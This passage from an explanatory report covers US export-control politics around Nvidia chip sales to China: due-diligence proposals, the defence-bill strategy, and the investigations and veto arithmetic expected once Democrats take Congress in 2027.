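Such a duty would have helped more here than a Blackwell ban, if it set a standard of proof. Nvidia did check Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders, so a law that only required a check would have changed nothing. A requirement to find and interview the owner might have led Nvidia to the accounting firm where reporters found that staff could not reach him. Nvidia could fairly reply that it often sells to server makers and never meets the final buyer, so the law would have to cover those companies as well.

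#### The case against using the defence bill

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues that keeping the chip bills out of the defence bill would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. His procedural point is reasonable, because a member who thinks the MATCH Act is a mistake cannot vote against it without also voting against the defence bill. But opponents of chip controls have benefited from the same process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got negotiators to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked how Huang could now support it.

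### After the Democrats take over

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. This is one reason Moolenaar and Mast want export-control legislation "before the end of the year", as they said when the Select Committee on the CCP released Huang's transcript.

The investigations will probably change more than the bills will. Warren, Meeks and Himes are the senior Democrats on their committees and would normally become chairs. Democrats could then use subpoenas to pursue the requests they sent to the administration in November. The House would also have to vote to re-create the China committee, which expires at the end of each Congress.

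A new Democratic majority could investigate without Trump's signature, but it may take a long time. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute one of his officials for defying a Democratic committee, so Democrats would have to sue. They subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in 2019 and got his testimony two years later. Nvidia's directors and employees would find it harder to resist a subpoena because they cannot claim the president's privileges for themselves.

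Republicans have also pursued Huang hard, so Nvidia's position may change less than Lutnick's. The Associated Press article *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang’s bruising week* (2026) quotes Shaoyu Yuan of New York University, who expects the political damage to "gradually turn into business damage", for example through longer licence reviews.

Passing new laws is harder. Warren told the hearing that she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development generally. Chip controls have support from both parties, but they could lose some Republican backing if Democrats combine them with rules that Republicans dislike.

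Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will not have that many seats, so they would need many Republican votes. Vetoing the defence bill would be riskier for him than vetoing a separate chip bill, because it would also hold up military policy. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over social media law and the names of army bases. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, two days before that Congress ended.

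White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". His statement is consistent with a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but he did not promise that Trump would sign one.
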